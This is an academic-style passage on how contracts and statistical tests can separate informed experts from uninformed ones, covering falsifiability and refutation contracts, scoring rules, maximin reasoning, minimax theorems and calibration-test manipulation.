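Only the ratio of the two amounts appears in these formulas, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the fine. A very small reward therefore deters the ignorant expert no better than a very large fine does. However, the model leaves out the cost of preparing a theory. If that cost to the expert exceeds *u*, a small reward will deter both informed and ignorant experts, even without a fine.

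### Deadlines for refutation

The expert stays safe by making each block longer than the last, so the tester might try to limit their length. She could require that after every finite record, the theory forbids some continuation of at most *K* periods, with the same *K* for every record.

If all outcomes are equally likely in every period, the data will now refute every theory she accepts. Whatever has happened so far, the theory forbids some continuation of *K* or fewer periods, and the chance that the data follow it is at least 1/*n*ᴷ. If they don't, the same argument applies to the next *K* periods. The chance of surviving *m* such stretches is therefore at most

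(1 − 1/*n*ᴷ)ᵐ,

which shrinks to zero as *m* grows. With two outcomes and a *K* of 3, it is about 7% after 60 draws.

The ignorant expert has to consider the process with equal probabilities, under which every theory has an expected payoff of *u* − *d*, the reward minus the fine, so randomising among theories can't help. No path can give less, so *u* − *d* is also the worst-case value, and any fine larger than the reward deters the expert. But an informed expert who knows that the outcomes are equally likely expects the same loss and refuses too. The deadline suits a tester who wants to hear only about processes with strong regularities, such as one in which two red balls never come up in a row.

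She may also have to wait a long time. With two outcomes and a *K* of 41, an ignorant expert can forbid one random string in each stretch of 21 draws. This just meets the limit, because even if the first draw of a stretch departs from its forbidden string, the next stretch ends 41 draws later. If the reward is 1 and the fine is 2, she needs a 50% chance of refutation to deter this expert, which takes about 30 million draws, or 84,000 years of daily data. With a fine of a million, she needs only three stretches, or 63 days.

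If the limit grew slowly with time, the ignorant expert's strategy could work again. For example, the expert could give block number *k* a length of 21 + 2 log₂ *k* periods, rounded up. The chance of a match in that block is then at most 2⁻²¹/*k*², and the chances for all the blocks add up to less than 0.8 in a million. Even the millionth block is only 61 periods long. But if block *k* has about 21 + log₂ *k* periods, the chances shrink only roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. Their sum then grows without bound, and the data are certain to refute the theory eventually.

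### Any doubt about hedging

All these plans assume that the expert gives full credit to the coin tosses, as Raiffa recommended. Let *w* be the weight that an expert puts on Raiffa's view, and 1 − *w* the weight on his critics' view that the tosses offer no protection. Any theory the plan selects fails on some path, so the critics value the plan at *u* − *d*. The combined value is

*w*(*u* − *qd*) + (1 − *w*)(*u* − *d*) = *u* − *d*(1 − *w*) − *wqd*.

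The expert can make *q* as small as necessary by using longer blocks, which leaves a value of about *u* − *d*(1 − *w*). The choice of blocks does not affect *w*. With a reward of 1 and a fine of 100, the expert signs only if *w* is above 99%. With a fine of a million, *w* must be above 99.9999%.

This is the formula from Saito's model, with *w* in place of his δ. His theorem covers only random choices among finitely many acts, but the full plan draws from infinitely many theories. If the tester stops on a known date, though, only finitely many strings matter and the theorem applies directly.

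The weight can also represent a belief. An expert may think there is one chance in a thousand that somebody who controls the data will see the theory and deliberately produce a forbidden string. With a reward of 1 and a fine of a million, the contract is then worth about −999. Longer blocks do not help, because that person can still read the theory and produce a string it forbids. To break even, the expert must be about 99.9999% sure that nobody will do this. A rainfall forecaster can reasonably be that sure, but it would be harder for someone who forecasts a market price.

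Olszewski and Sandroni's expert is therefore the most pessimistic only among experts who give the coin its full value. An expert who doubts that value even slightly is more pessimistic, and a large enough fine will deter them.

### The logarithmic score

An unlimited penalty may not deter an expert who can avoid exposure to it. The falsifiability contract prevents the expert from avoiding it by requiring the theory to give some records probability zero. The logarithmic score, a standard method for grading forecasts, doesn't require a forecaster to give any outcome probability zero. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, 4.6 for 1%, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero.

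Suppose the tester pays log *n* in advance for a forecast of one draw with *n* possible colours, then charges the expert by this score. The expert's payoff is log *n* + log *p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of the colour that comes out. With two colours, the payment is 0.69 and the payoffs are as follows:

| Forecast probability of red | Red ball comes out | Black ball comes out | Worst case |
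|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −∞ | −∞ |

An ignorant expert who gives every colour the same probability, 1/*n*, breaks even whatever happens. Any other forecast gives some colour a probability below 1/*n* and loses if that colour comes out. The equal-probability forecast is thus the expert's single best choice, and the expert doesn't need to randomize.

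Tossing a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 for red would make things worse. The expert's expected payoff would be −0.51 whichever colour comes up, compared with 0 for reporting the average, 0.5. This is because the logarithm falls more when the forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.1 than it rises when the forecast increases from 0.5 to 0.9. An expert who has to name a colour cannot report an average of red and black, and can spread the risk only by choosing at random.

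Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, proved a more general result about a forecaster who knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set and wants to minimize the worst expected penalty. If the set is closed and convex, then under very general conditions the best forecast is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is also the average penalty for someone who knows the distribution and reports it truthfully. If the set contains every distribution over *n* outcomes, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, log *n*.

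Their result also covers partial knowledge. Suppose an expert knows that 60% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The best forecast is 0.6 for red and 0.2 for each other colour. Its expected charge is 0.95 for every urn that fits the description, since the charge is the same whether a black or a yellow ball is drawn. Grünwald and Dawid call a choice with this property an equaliser rule. If the tester pays log 3, or 1.10, the expert gains 0.15 on average without knowing how many black balls there are.

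An informed expert's expected payoff is never negative under this contract. For *n* colours, it equals log *n* minus the entropy of the true distribution. An expert who has seen an urn with 90% red balls expects to gain 0.37, while one who has seen equal numbers of red and black balls expects to break even. The contract therefore attracts both ignorant and informed experts. Reducing the payment from 0.69 to 0.6 turns away both the ignorant expert and every informed expert who has seen an urn with between about 29% and 71% red balls.

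The unlimited penalty makes little difference to the choice of an expert who knows nothing about the odds. The Brier score penalizes forecasters by the squared errors in their probabilities, so its penalties have an upper limit. Grünwald and Dawid found that when such an expert faces two outcomes, the forecast with the best worst-case Brier score is also 1/2 for each.

### When worst cases have no lower limit

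For any known finite fine, the falsifiability contract has only two possible payoffs, *u* and *u* − *d*, so it fits easily within the theory of the worst-case rule, but infinite and unlimited penalties don't. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, used lotteries with finitely many prizes. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, derived worst-case criteria for statisticians who suspect their models are wrong, and also assumed bounded losses. They proved their result first for losses that take finitely many values, then used a continuity axiom to extend it to all bounded losses.

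This kind of extension is possible because payoffs are bounded. Suppose a loss always lies between 0 and 100. Rounding it down to the nearest hundredth gives a simple loss, one with finitely many values, and rounding it up gives another. The value of the original loss must lie between the values of these two, and finer rounding brings those values as close together as one likes. If the loss has no upper limit, no simple loss lies above it, so its value can't be bounded this way.

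A gamble may have no expected payoff. For example, a gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, −4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, −16 with probability 1/16, and so on, has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Grünwald and Dawid allow an expected loss to be infinite but leave it undefined in cases like this one.

A worst case of minus infinity also breaks the continuity axiom. If a sure payoff of 1 is better than a sure payoff of 0, and 0 is better than some act *f*, the axiom requires that 1 with a small enough chance of *f* is still better than 0. But if *f* is worth minus infinity, any mixture of 1 and *f* is also worth minus infinity, however small the chance of *f*.

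The rule then stops distinguishing between very different acts. Suppose an expert has to submit a theory and the fine for being refuted is infinite. "Every ball will be red" is worth minus infinity because a black ball may be drawn. A random plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of refutation is also worth minus infinity. A pessimist is indifferent between them, although almost anyone else would choose the random plan.

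Grünwald and Dawid compare choices with infinite expected losses under a known distribution by taking the expected difference between the losses instead of the difference between the expectations. A pessimist can make a similar comparison if one act is better on every path. For example, paying 1 a day for as long as a drought lasts is always better than paying 1,000 a day, even if both worst cases are infinite. But this doesn't help the expert who has to submit a theory, because each choice is better on some paths. If every ball turns out to be red, it is safe to have submitted the theory that predicted this, while the random plan still carries its tiny risk of an infinite fine.

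### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's conditions

Even a finite disaster can dominate a decision if the agent looks only at the worst outcome. The economist Harsanyi (1975) used this in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* to attack the maximin principle, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who had applied the principle to an imagined choice between societies by people who don't know what place they will have in them.

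In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid local job or an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than a poor job, so the maximin principle requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi wrote that anyone who followed this principle could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He considered it "extremely irrational" to let very unlikely misfortunes settle a decision.

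The objection is strong against anyone who treats a well-studied risk as complete ignorance, but much weaker against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which lets the agent use what is known about the odds. Suppose the New York job is worth 0, the Chicago job 1 and death −100,000. If the agent knows that the chance of a crash is at most one in a million, the flight has a worst-case expected value of about 0.9, so the agent takes it. Only an agent who can't rule out that the plane is certain to crash would value the flight at −100,000.

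If death has a utility of minus infinity, the agent refuses to fly at any positive risk, and so does Harsanyi's expected-utility maximiser. The problem then comes from the infinite loss, which both theories rule out with a continuity axiom. Harsanyi also assumed that staying in New York carries no risk of death. If staying carries even a slight risk, both jobs have the same worst outcome, and the maximin principle no longer favours New York.

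Rawls didn't recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he set three conditions for using it:

- The person has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The safe option guarantees an acceptable result, and the person cares relatively little about gaining more than that.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the person could not accept.

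He later gave the first condition only a minor role and relied on the other two. He also argued that the choice between societies is unusual because people make it once, can't renegotiate it and have all their future prospects at stake.

Rawls himself gave an example in which maximin is a bad rule. One option pays either 0 or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 1,000, maximin picks the second option, giving up a chance of 1,000 because the second option's worst payoff is 0.001 higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this choice would be sensible if the person needed 1/*n* to stay alive. This is true, but an expected-utility maximiser who gave the two outcomes equal chances could make the same choice, because a payoff of 0 would then mean death and have a correspondingly low utility. The case fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin is reasonable only where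 it leads to nearly the same expected utility as the best alternative.

His claim is harder to apply when there are no probabilities for calculating expected utility. Harsanyi assumed that each person in Rawls's imagined choice has an equal chance of occupying any position in society. Philosophers still dispute this assumption. Lara Buchak uses a version of it to defend a form of utilitarianism, and Weithman replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that this version is untenable. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called his view of fair distribution and the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things". An objection to the rule therefore doesn't settle whether a society should give priority to its worst-off members.

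An expected-utility maximiser like Harsanyi would sign the tester's contract with a reward of 1 and a fine of a million, because the random plan keeps the chance of refutation below one in a million on every path. Olszewski and Sandroni's extreme pessimist would sign for the same reason. Someone who applied Rawls's last two conditions would probably refuse, since the reward is small, refusing is acceptable and the fine may be unbearable. His first condition favours signing, because the expert knows the plan's chance of refutation despite knowing nothing about the data.

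## Why contracts that suit every informed expert also suit uninformed ones

In the one-draw contract, the ignorant expert signs under the same condition as the informed experts, *u* ≥ *d*/*n*. More generally, if a contract gives an expert who knows the true process a positive expected payoff, whatever that process is, then under fairly mild conditions an expert who knows nothing can also secure one by choosing a theory at random. This has little to do with falsifiability. The proof treats the contract as a game against Nature, like the one Wald described.

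### The order of moves

In a zero-sum game, Nature chooses the data-generating process *P*, and the expert chooses a random plan ζ for picking a theory. The expert's expected payoff is *H*(*P*, ζ).

Suppose first that Nature moves first and the expert sees the choice. The expert is then informed and can simply report *P*. If every informed expert gains at least some amount δ above zero, then

min over *P* of [sup over ζ of *H*(*P*, ζ)] ≥ δ,

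where "sup" stands for the highest value that the expert can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The ignorant expert has to move first instead, and a pessimist assumes that Nature will answer with the worst process for the chosen plan. This position is worth

sup over ζ of [min over *P* of *H*(*P*, ζ)].

Moving first is usually a disadvantage, but a minimax theorem gives conditions under which it is not, as long as the first mover can randomise. The value of the game is then the same whichever player moves first, and the uninformed expert has a single plan that is worth almost δ or more against every process.

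In the contract with two colours, a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3, an informed expert's expected payoff is lowest when the urn is evenly split, where it is 0.5. An uninformed expert can guarantee the same expected payoff from every urn by tossing a coin to choose the colour.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, suggest that the deeper reason is that Nature gains nothing by randomising. A lottery over processes is itself a process. If Nature announced a lottery that no expert could beat, an expert could report the resulting average process as a theory.

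Like Raiffa's calculation, the argument relies on the plan's value before the draw, so it does not help an expert who thinks Nature can respond to the result.

### Fan's theorem

Olszewski and Sandroni's proofs rely on a theorem that the mathematician Ky Fan published in 1953. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the expert's payoff when Nature chooses *x* from a set *X* and the expert chooses *y* from a set *Y*. Suppose that

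- *X* is a compact Hausdorff space, and *Y* is a convex subset of a linear space;
- for every *y*, *f*(*x*, *y*) is lower semicontinuous in *x*;
- *f* is convex in *x* and concave in *y*.

Then min over *x* of [sup over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)] = sup over *y* of [min over *x* of *f*(*x*, *y*)].

The third condition holds for any contract because an expected payoff is an average over processes and over theories. The "Hausdorff" condition is technical and also holds here. Compactness and lower semicontinuity need more attention. Roughly, a set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a part that gets closer and closer to some member of the set. A payoff is lower semicontinuous if it never jumps up at such a limit, so Nature can do at least as much harm by choosing the limit as by getting ever closer to it.

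A small game shows what goes wrong otherwise. Nature and the expert each pick a whole number, and the expert wins 1 if their number is at least as large as Nature's. An expert who sees Nature's number before choosing always wins, so moving second is worth 1. An expert who moves first can randomise in any way, but Nature can always pick a number so large that the expert has almost no chance of reaching it, so moving first is worth 0.

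The set of whole numbers isn't compact, because it is unbounded. Adding "infinity" to Nature's options makes them compact, but the theorem still doesn't apply. If the expert wins when Nature picks infinity, the payoff jumps from 0 for very large numbers to 1 at infinity, so it isn't lower semicontinuous. If the expert loses when Nature picks infinity, the payoff is lower semicontinuous, but the expert no longer has a good reply to every choice.

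The set of possible data paths is compact when two paths count as close if they agree for a long time. For example, in any infinite list of paths made of red and black, infinitely many start with the same colour, infinitely many of those share a second colour, and so on. These shared colours form a path that some paths in the list get arbitrarily close to. The set of processes is also compact, so whether the theorem applies depends on how the contract pays.

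### A forecast of one event

Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, first applied this argument to a single event with outcome 0 or 1. The expert announces a probability *p* of outcome 1, and the contract specifies a transfer to or from the expert for each outcome. They proved that if every informed expert gains at least some fixed δ by reporting truthfully, the uninformed expert also accepts the contract.

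They also showed where the margin δ comes from. Their informed expert knows the probability only approximately, and must be willing to sign even if the bad outcome is slightly more likely than expected. They assume that making any payment to the tester leaves the expert worse off by at least some minimum amount, for example because paying takes time. If that minimum is 0.4 and the informed expert can tolerate an error of 0.01 in the probability, then the expected gain at the announced probability must be at least 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004.

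Their example has an expert whose utility equals wealth, and these transfers:

| Outcome | Expert announces *p* ≥ 0.5 | Expert announces *p* < 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 − *p*)² + 1.1 | (1 − *p*)² − 1.4 |
| 0 | *p*² − 1.4 | *p*² + 1.1 |

An honest informed expert always expects to gain. The gain is smallest, 0.1, when the true probability is 0.5, and largest, 1.1, when the outcome is certain. For an ignorant expert, any single announcement can lead to a loss, but a mixture of two can't:

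| Announcement | Outcome 1 | Outcome 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| Just under 0.5 | about −1.15 | about 1.35 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 or just under 0.5, with equal chances | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| 0 or 1, with equal chances | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An expert who announces a fixed probability would refuse the contract even with some knowledge if their range of probabilities for outcome 1 extends below 0.27 and above 0.73, because every fixed announcement then has a negative worst-case value. But tossing a coin to decide whether to announce 0.5 or a number just below it has a worst-case value of about 0.1, which is what an honest expert expects when the true probability is 0.5.

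Tossing a coin to decide whether to announce 0 or 1 is worth even more to the ignorant expert, who doesn't have to be honest. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that informed experts tell the truth, which makes the tester's task easier. This example depends on that assumption, because an expert who knows that outcome 1 has a probability of 0.7 expects 0.56 from saying so but 0.65 from announcing 1.

Insurers can often design policies that only people with certain risks will buy, but the tester can turn the ignorant expert away only by losing some informed experts too, as in the one-draw contract. If she lowers all the transfers in the example by 0.4, the ignorant expert's best mixture is worth −0.05, so that expert refuses the contract. But every honest expert who knows that the probability is between about 0.37 and 0.63 also refuses.

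### Many periods

The second theorem in *Contracts and uncertainty* covers an infinite sequence of outcomes, with a transfer in each period that can depend on the theory and on all the data so far. It adds the conditions that the transfers for each theory are bounded and that the expert discounts the future, so that a unit of utility in period *t* counts as β*ᵗ* with β below 1. Under these conditions, if every informed expert gains at least some fixed amount, the uninformed expert can also secure a positive amount on every path.

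These conditions ensure that transfers in the distant future barely affect the expert's payoff. For example, if no transfer changes the expert's utility by more than 1 and β is 0.99, the transfers from period 1,000 onwards are worth at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰/0.01, or about 0.004, in total. Two paths that agree for the first 1,000 periods therefore give nearly the same payoff, so the payoff is continuous and Fan's theorem applies.

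The uninformed expert needs to randomise over only a finite list of theories. Such a list would be useless in the falsifiability contract, where a single path can refute every theory on it. The theorem proves that a suitable list exists but gives no practical way to find it. Olszewski and Sandroni's plan with forbidden strings is much more explicit.

### Contracts that only pay for success

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni also considered contracts without discounting. In a verification contract, the expert may have to pay a fee when submitting the theory, but once data arrive, the expert can only gain. The tester might pay out whenever the data look consistent with the theory, by any standard she likes. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if informed experts accept a verification contract, the uninformed expert accepts it too, provided that total payoffs are bounded and change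 continuously with the path and with the theory.

Fan's theorem has a condition that is easier to satisfy when the expert's running total of payments can never fall. On any path, the expert earns nearly all of the total within some finite number of periods. On any other path that matches it for that long, the expert has already earned nearly as much, and later periods cannot reduce that amount. The payoff on nearby paths is therefore never much lower than on the path itself, which is what lower semicontinuity requires.

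Late fines break this pattern. If the theory is "every ball will be red", the expert pays the fine if a black ball follows a million red ones, but not if every ball is red, so the payoff jumps up at the limit. This is why Olszewski and Sandroni needed a separate proof for the falsifiability contract. It is also why a refutation contract, which leaves the expert only able to lose once data arrive, might still deter an ignorant expert.

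With a deadline, a contract that penalizes failure can be rewritten as a verification contract. Suppose the tester will stop after 1,000 periods. Instead of paying *u* now and charging *d* if the theory fails, she could charge *d* − *u* now and pay *d* at the end if the theory has survived. Without discounting, the expert's total payoff is the same on every path. This doesn't work if the data never end, because she can never declare that the theory has survived.

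### Paying to become informed

A tester who can't identify ignorant experts might hope that a good contract would at least encourage them to learn something first. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that verification contracts fail here as well. Suppose the expert can learn the true process at a cost *c*. Before doing so, the expert has no idea what they will learn, so a pessimist values the information at the worst process they might discover:

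value of becoming informed = (lowest expected payoff of an informed expert over all processes) − *c*.

By the minimax argument, an expert without any information can use a random plan to get as close as they like to that lowest payoff. The expert therefore prefers to stay ignorant if learning the process has any cost. Suppose the contract pays 1 if the data fall in a set that has a 95% probability under the submitted theory. Learning the process at a cost of 0.01 is worth 0.94, while a suitable random plan is worth more than 0.94 and possibly almost 0.95. This result needs only mild technical conditions and, unlike the acceptance result, does not require continuity.

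But the result depends heavily on pessimism. The contract with two colours is equivalent to a fee of 1 and a payment of 3 if the named colour does not come up. The pessimist values this contract at 0.5 whether he looks inside the urn or tosses a coin. An expert who considered every share of red balls equally likely would expect to get 1.25 after looking, and would pay up to 0.75 for the chance to look. The pessimist refuses to pay because the urn might be evenly split, and the money would then be wasted.

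### Passing a calibration test

A statistical test is a contract with only two results. The expert gains *w* by passing and loses *l* by failing, so a plan is worth *qw* − (1 − *q*)*l*, where *q* is its lowest chance of passing. Pomatto uses these payoffs in *Calibration and Approachability* to connect tests with Wald's criterion. If an ignorant expert can pass as reliably as an informed one, no choice of *w* and *l* will separate them.

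The best-known example is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for every other forecast. Anyone who forecasts the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. But if dry and rainy days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated too, as is one who gets every day right. A forecaster who says 10% for every dry day and 90% for every rainy day is not, although those forecasts are more useful than 50%.

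A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can't be sure of passing a calibration test without randomising, because it might rain every day the forecast is below 50% and on no others. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that such a forecaster can be almost certain of being calibrated in the long run by randomising.

Their later survey gives a proof by the minimax theorem. The forecaster may use only multiples of 1/*k*. The score is the sum, over these forecast values, of the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency of rain on the days it was used, weighted by the share of days on which it was used. Suppose the forecaster knows the odds with which Nature will choose the whole sequence of weather. Each morning the forecaster can then work out the chance of rain given the weather so far and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. If there are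 enough days, the expected score is below 1/*k*. Both players have finitely many strategies, so the theorem implies that some random method achieves nearly the same expected score on every sequence.

Foster and Vohra also found an explicit method, which Pomatto illustrates with just two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The aim is for rain to fall on at most about half of the 25% days and at least about half of the 75% days. The forecaster tracks two errors:

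- *E*, the number of rainy days minus the number of dry days among the 25% days;
- *D*, the number of dry days minus the number of rainy days among the 75% days.

If *D* is zero or negative, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if *E* is zero or negative, the forecaster says 25%. If both are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and 75% with probability *E*/(*D* + *E*).

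Suppose *E* is 6 and *D* is 2, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 1/4. If it rains, *E* rises to 7 with probability 1/4, and *D* falls to 1 with probability 3/4. The sum *E*² + *D*², now 40, becomes 53 or 37. If it stays dry, *E* falls to 5 or *D* rises to 3 with the same probabilities, and the sum becomes 29 or 45. The average is 41 in either case. Counting negative errors as zero, the sum never grows by more than 1 a day on average, so after 10,000 days the errors should typically be no more than about 100, or 1% of the days.

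Stricter calibration tests don't help much. If the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall and on odd and even days separately. A tester could catch this forecast by checking only the days that follow two dry ones, which are always rainy. But Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable collection of such checks, including every check a computer program could carry out.

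### Tests in general

An ignorant forecaster can exploit any test that rarely fails honest experts. Suppose a test is decided after one day and may fail a truthful expert at most 5% of the time. If the test failed a forecast of a 50% chance of rain after a rainy day, or after a dry one, it would have a 50% chance of failing an expert who gave that forecast truthfully. So the test must pass this forecast whatever the weather, and an ignorant forecaster can safely give it. Over many days, there may be no single safe forecast, but choosing a forecast at random can still be safe.

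Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, used Fan's theorem to prove the first general result. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, and Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, extended it to tests without a deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, allowed any test but proved a weaker conclusion. All four results assume that the test passes an expert who reports the truth with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the true process is. An ignorant expert can then pass with a probability as close to 1 − ε as they like, within the following limits:

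| Theorem | What the tester may use | When she may reject | How long the expert is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | Data and the forecasts actually made | By a fixed date | Until that date |
| Olszewski and Sandroni, future-independent tests | Data and all the theory's forecasts up to the present period | After any finite record | Forever |
| Shmaya | Data and the forecasts actually made | After any record, even an infinite one | Forever |
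| Olszewski and Sandroni, all tests | Data and the whole theory | At any time | For any number of periods chosen in advance |

In the second theorem, the tester may consider what the theory would have predicted yesterday if the weather had been different, but not what it predicts for next week. Olszewski and Sandroni give the example of a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster can pass this weak test without randomising. He says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals then always differ by half a day, so after 100 days the averages differ by only 0.005.

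Shmaya's tester can wait for the whole infinite record, so the payoff may jump at a limit and Fan's theorem no longer applies. Shmaya instead used Donald Martin's theorem about infinite games, which covers tests that are Borel functions, a very broad class that includes the usual calibration tests. Using the axiom of choice, he also proved that some non-Borel test exists that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, but such a test is little use to a tester who has to reach a verdict.

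The fourth theorem matters most in practice because real testers have deadlines. To prove it, Olszewski and Sandroni cut the test off after *m* periods, so that it rejects a theory only if the first *m* outcomes suffice to reject it. This shortened test passes the true theory at least as often as the original does, and its result depends on finitely many outcomes, so the payoff is continuous and Fan's theorem applies. The fourth theorem still holds if the tester accepts only theories from a convex and compact set and knows that the true process belongs to it. An example is the set of exchangeable processes, in which the order of outcomes does not affect their probability.

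A test that fails some truthful experts can still pass ignorant ones. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) describes a test that passes a theory if it gave the observed record a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. If the benchmark happens to be the true process, an expert who reports it always fails, because the two probabilities are equal. Now suppose the benchmark gives each of two colours a probability of 1/2 on each of 10 draws, so that each of the 1,024 possible records has a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant expert can pick one record at random, rule it out and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This theory fails only if the ruled-out record occurs, so it passes with a probability of about 99.9%.

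### How much the worst case hides

These theorems compare an ignorant expert's lowest chance of passing with an informed expert's. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, argues that the pessimistic conclusion results largely from this comparison. In his example, a self-proclaimed expert reports the probability of rain tomorrow. The tester passes a report of 1/2 or more if it rains, and a report below 1/2 if it doesn't.

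If the true probability is *p*, an informed expert passes with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). The lowest this can be is 1/2, when *p* is 1/2. An ignorant expert can secure the same 1/2 by reporting a random number between 0 and 1, so the test looks worthless. But if all values of *p* are equally likely, the informed expert passes 3/4 of the time on average and the ignorant one still only 1/2. A tester who initially gives even odds that the expert is ignorant should raise that probability to 2/3 after a failure and lower it to 2/5 after a pass. (Silva gives 3/4 after a failure, which appears to be a slip.)

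Repeating the test 100 times would separate informed experts from ignorant ones. If the daily probabilities are independent, an informed expert should pass about 75 times and an ignorant one about 50. Requiring at least 63 passes would misclassify fewer than 1% of either group.

This does not contradict the theorems, because the test doesn't meet their main condition. If the true probability of rain were 1/2 every day, the pass mark of 63 would reject almost every informed expert. The tester trusts the test because she believes that many days are fairly predictable. If the probabilities were instead evenly spread between 0.45 and 0.55, an informed expert would predict correctly only 52.5% of the time, and the tester would need thousands of days to tell an informed expert from an uninformed one. A tester who faces Knightian uncertainty has no basis for choosing between these assumptions.

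Silva's criticism is still persuasive for weather, where long records show that forecasters can do much better than chance. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every process, but a tester may not need one. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* raises the related problem that this literature doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether the expert is informed. In Silva's example, the process that makes the two experts indistinguishable also makes an informed forecast useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

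Even a tester with a prior may fail to catch an impostor. In Silva's model, clients arrive one after another with private information, and the impostor uses what earlier clients revealed to advise later ones. Under certain conditions, the impostor predicts well enough that the clients never change their initial belief about whether the expert has a special ability. Silva took the idea from the oracle at Delphi, whose priests may have given good advice because so many influential visitors talked to them.

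## Contracts and conditions that turn uninformed experts away

In the falsifiability contract, ignorant experts can protect themselves because they choose which outcomes their theory rules out. Olszewski and Sandroni also constructed a refutation contract, in which the tester chooses which outcomes incur a fine. Every informed expert accepts this contract, and an ignorant pessimist refuses it even if the fine is only slightly larger than the reward.

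### A fine for a late black swan

The contract uses Popper's example of white swans. In each period someone observes one swan. The expert may submit any theory about the sequence, falsifiable or not, and receives a reward *u*. The tester then calculates a number *m* from the theory. If the first nonwhite swan appears after *m* or more white ones, the expert pays a fine of 1.

She chooses *m* large enough that the theory gives this event a probability of at most ε, where ε is a small number below *u*. Such an *m* exists for every theory because the event's probability shrinks to zero as *m* grows. Raising *m* removes paths from the event, and no path stays in it forever. A path with a nonwhite swan drops out once *m* exceeds the number of white swans before the first nonwhite one, and the all-white path was never in the event.

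The table shows the smallest suitable *m* for four theories when ε is 0.05.

| Theory | Probability that the first nonwhite swan follows *m* or more white ones | Smallest *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Every swan will be white | 0 | 0 |
| Each swan is white with probability 0.5 | 0.5ᵐ | 5 |
| Each swan is white with probability 0.9 | 0.9ᵐ | 29 |
| Each swan is white with probability 0.99 | 0.99ᵐ | 299 |

An informed expert who reports the true process pays the fine with probability at most ε, so their expected payoff is at least *u* − ε. With a reward of 0.1, that is at least 0.05. Nobody can get more than *u*, so an informed expert can't gain more than ε by lying.

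For an ignorant expert, every random plan has a negative worst-case value if *u* is below 1:

1. Take any random plan for choosing a theory. Let *G*(*k*) be the chance that it selects a theory whose *m* is *k* or less.
2. Every theory has a finite *m*, so *G*(*k*) rises towards 1 as *k* grows.
3. Consider a path with *k* white swans followed by a nonwhite one. The expert pays the fine on this path if the theory's *m* is *k* or less, so the expected payoff is *u* − *G*(*k*).
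4. For large *k*, this is as close to *u* − 1 as one likes, and no path gives less than *u* − 1.

Every plan therefore has a worst-case value of *u* − 1, the same as submitting a single theory without randomising. With a reward of 0.1, this value is −0.9, so the expert refuses.

### Why a small fine is enough

Under the falsifiability contract, any one path refutes only a tiny share of the theories the ignorant expert might have submitted. A long run of white swans followed by a black one is dangerous for nearly all theories at once. The expert can make the dangerous run longer by choosing a different theory, but Nature can always make it even longer.

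This is like the game in which Nature and the expert each pick a whole number and the larger one wins. Nature's number is the length of the white run, and the expert's is *m*. An informed expert knows how likely each run is and can report a theory with a large enough *m*, but an ignorant expert has to choose *m* before Nature picks its number.

Late fines make the payoff jump at a limit, as they do in the falsifiability contract. Here the limit is the all-white path. Because of the jump, Fan's minimax theorem does not apply. But the jump alone isn't enough to deter an ignorant expert, who can still find a safe random plan for the falsifiability contract.

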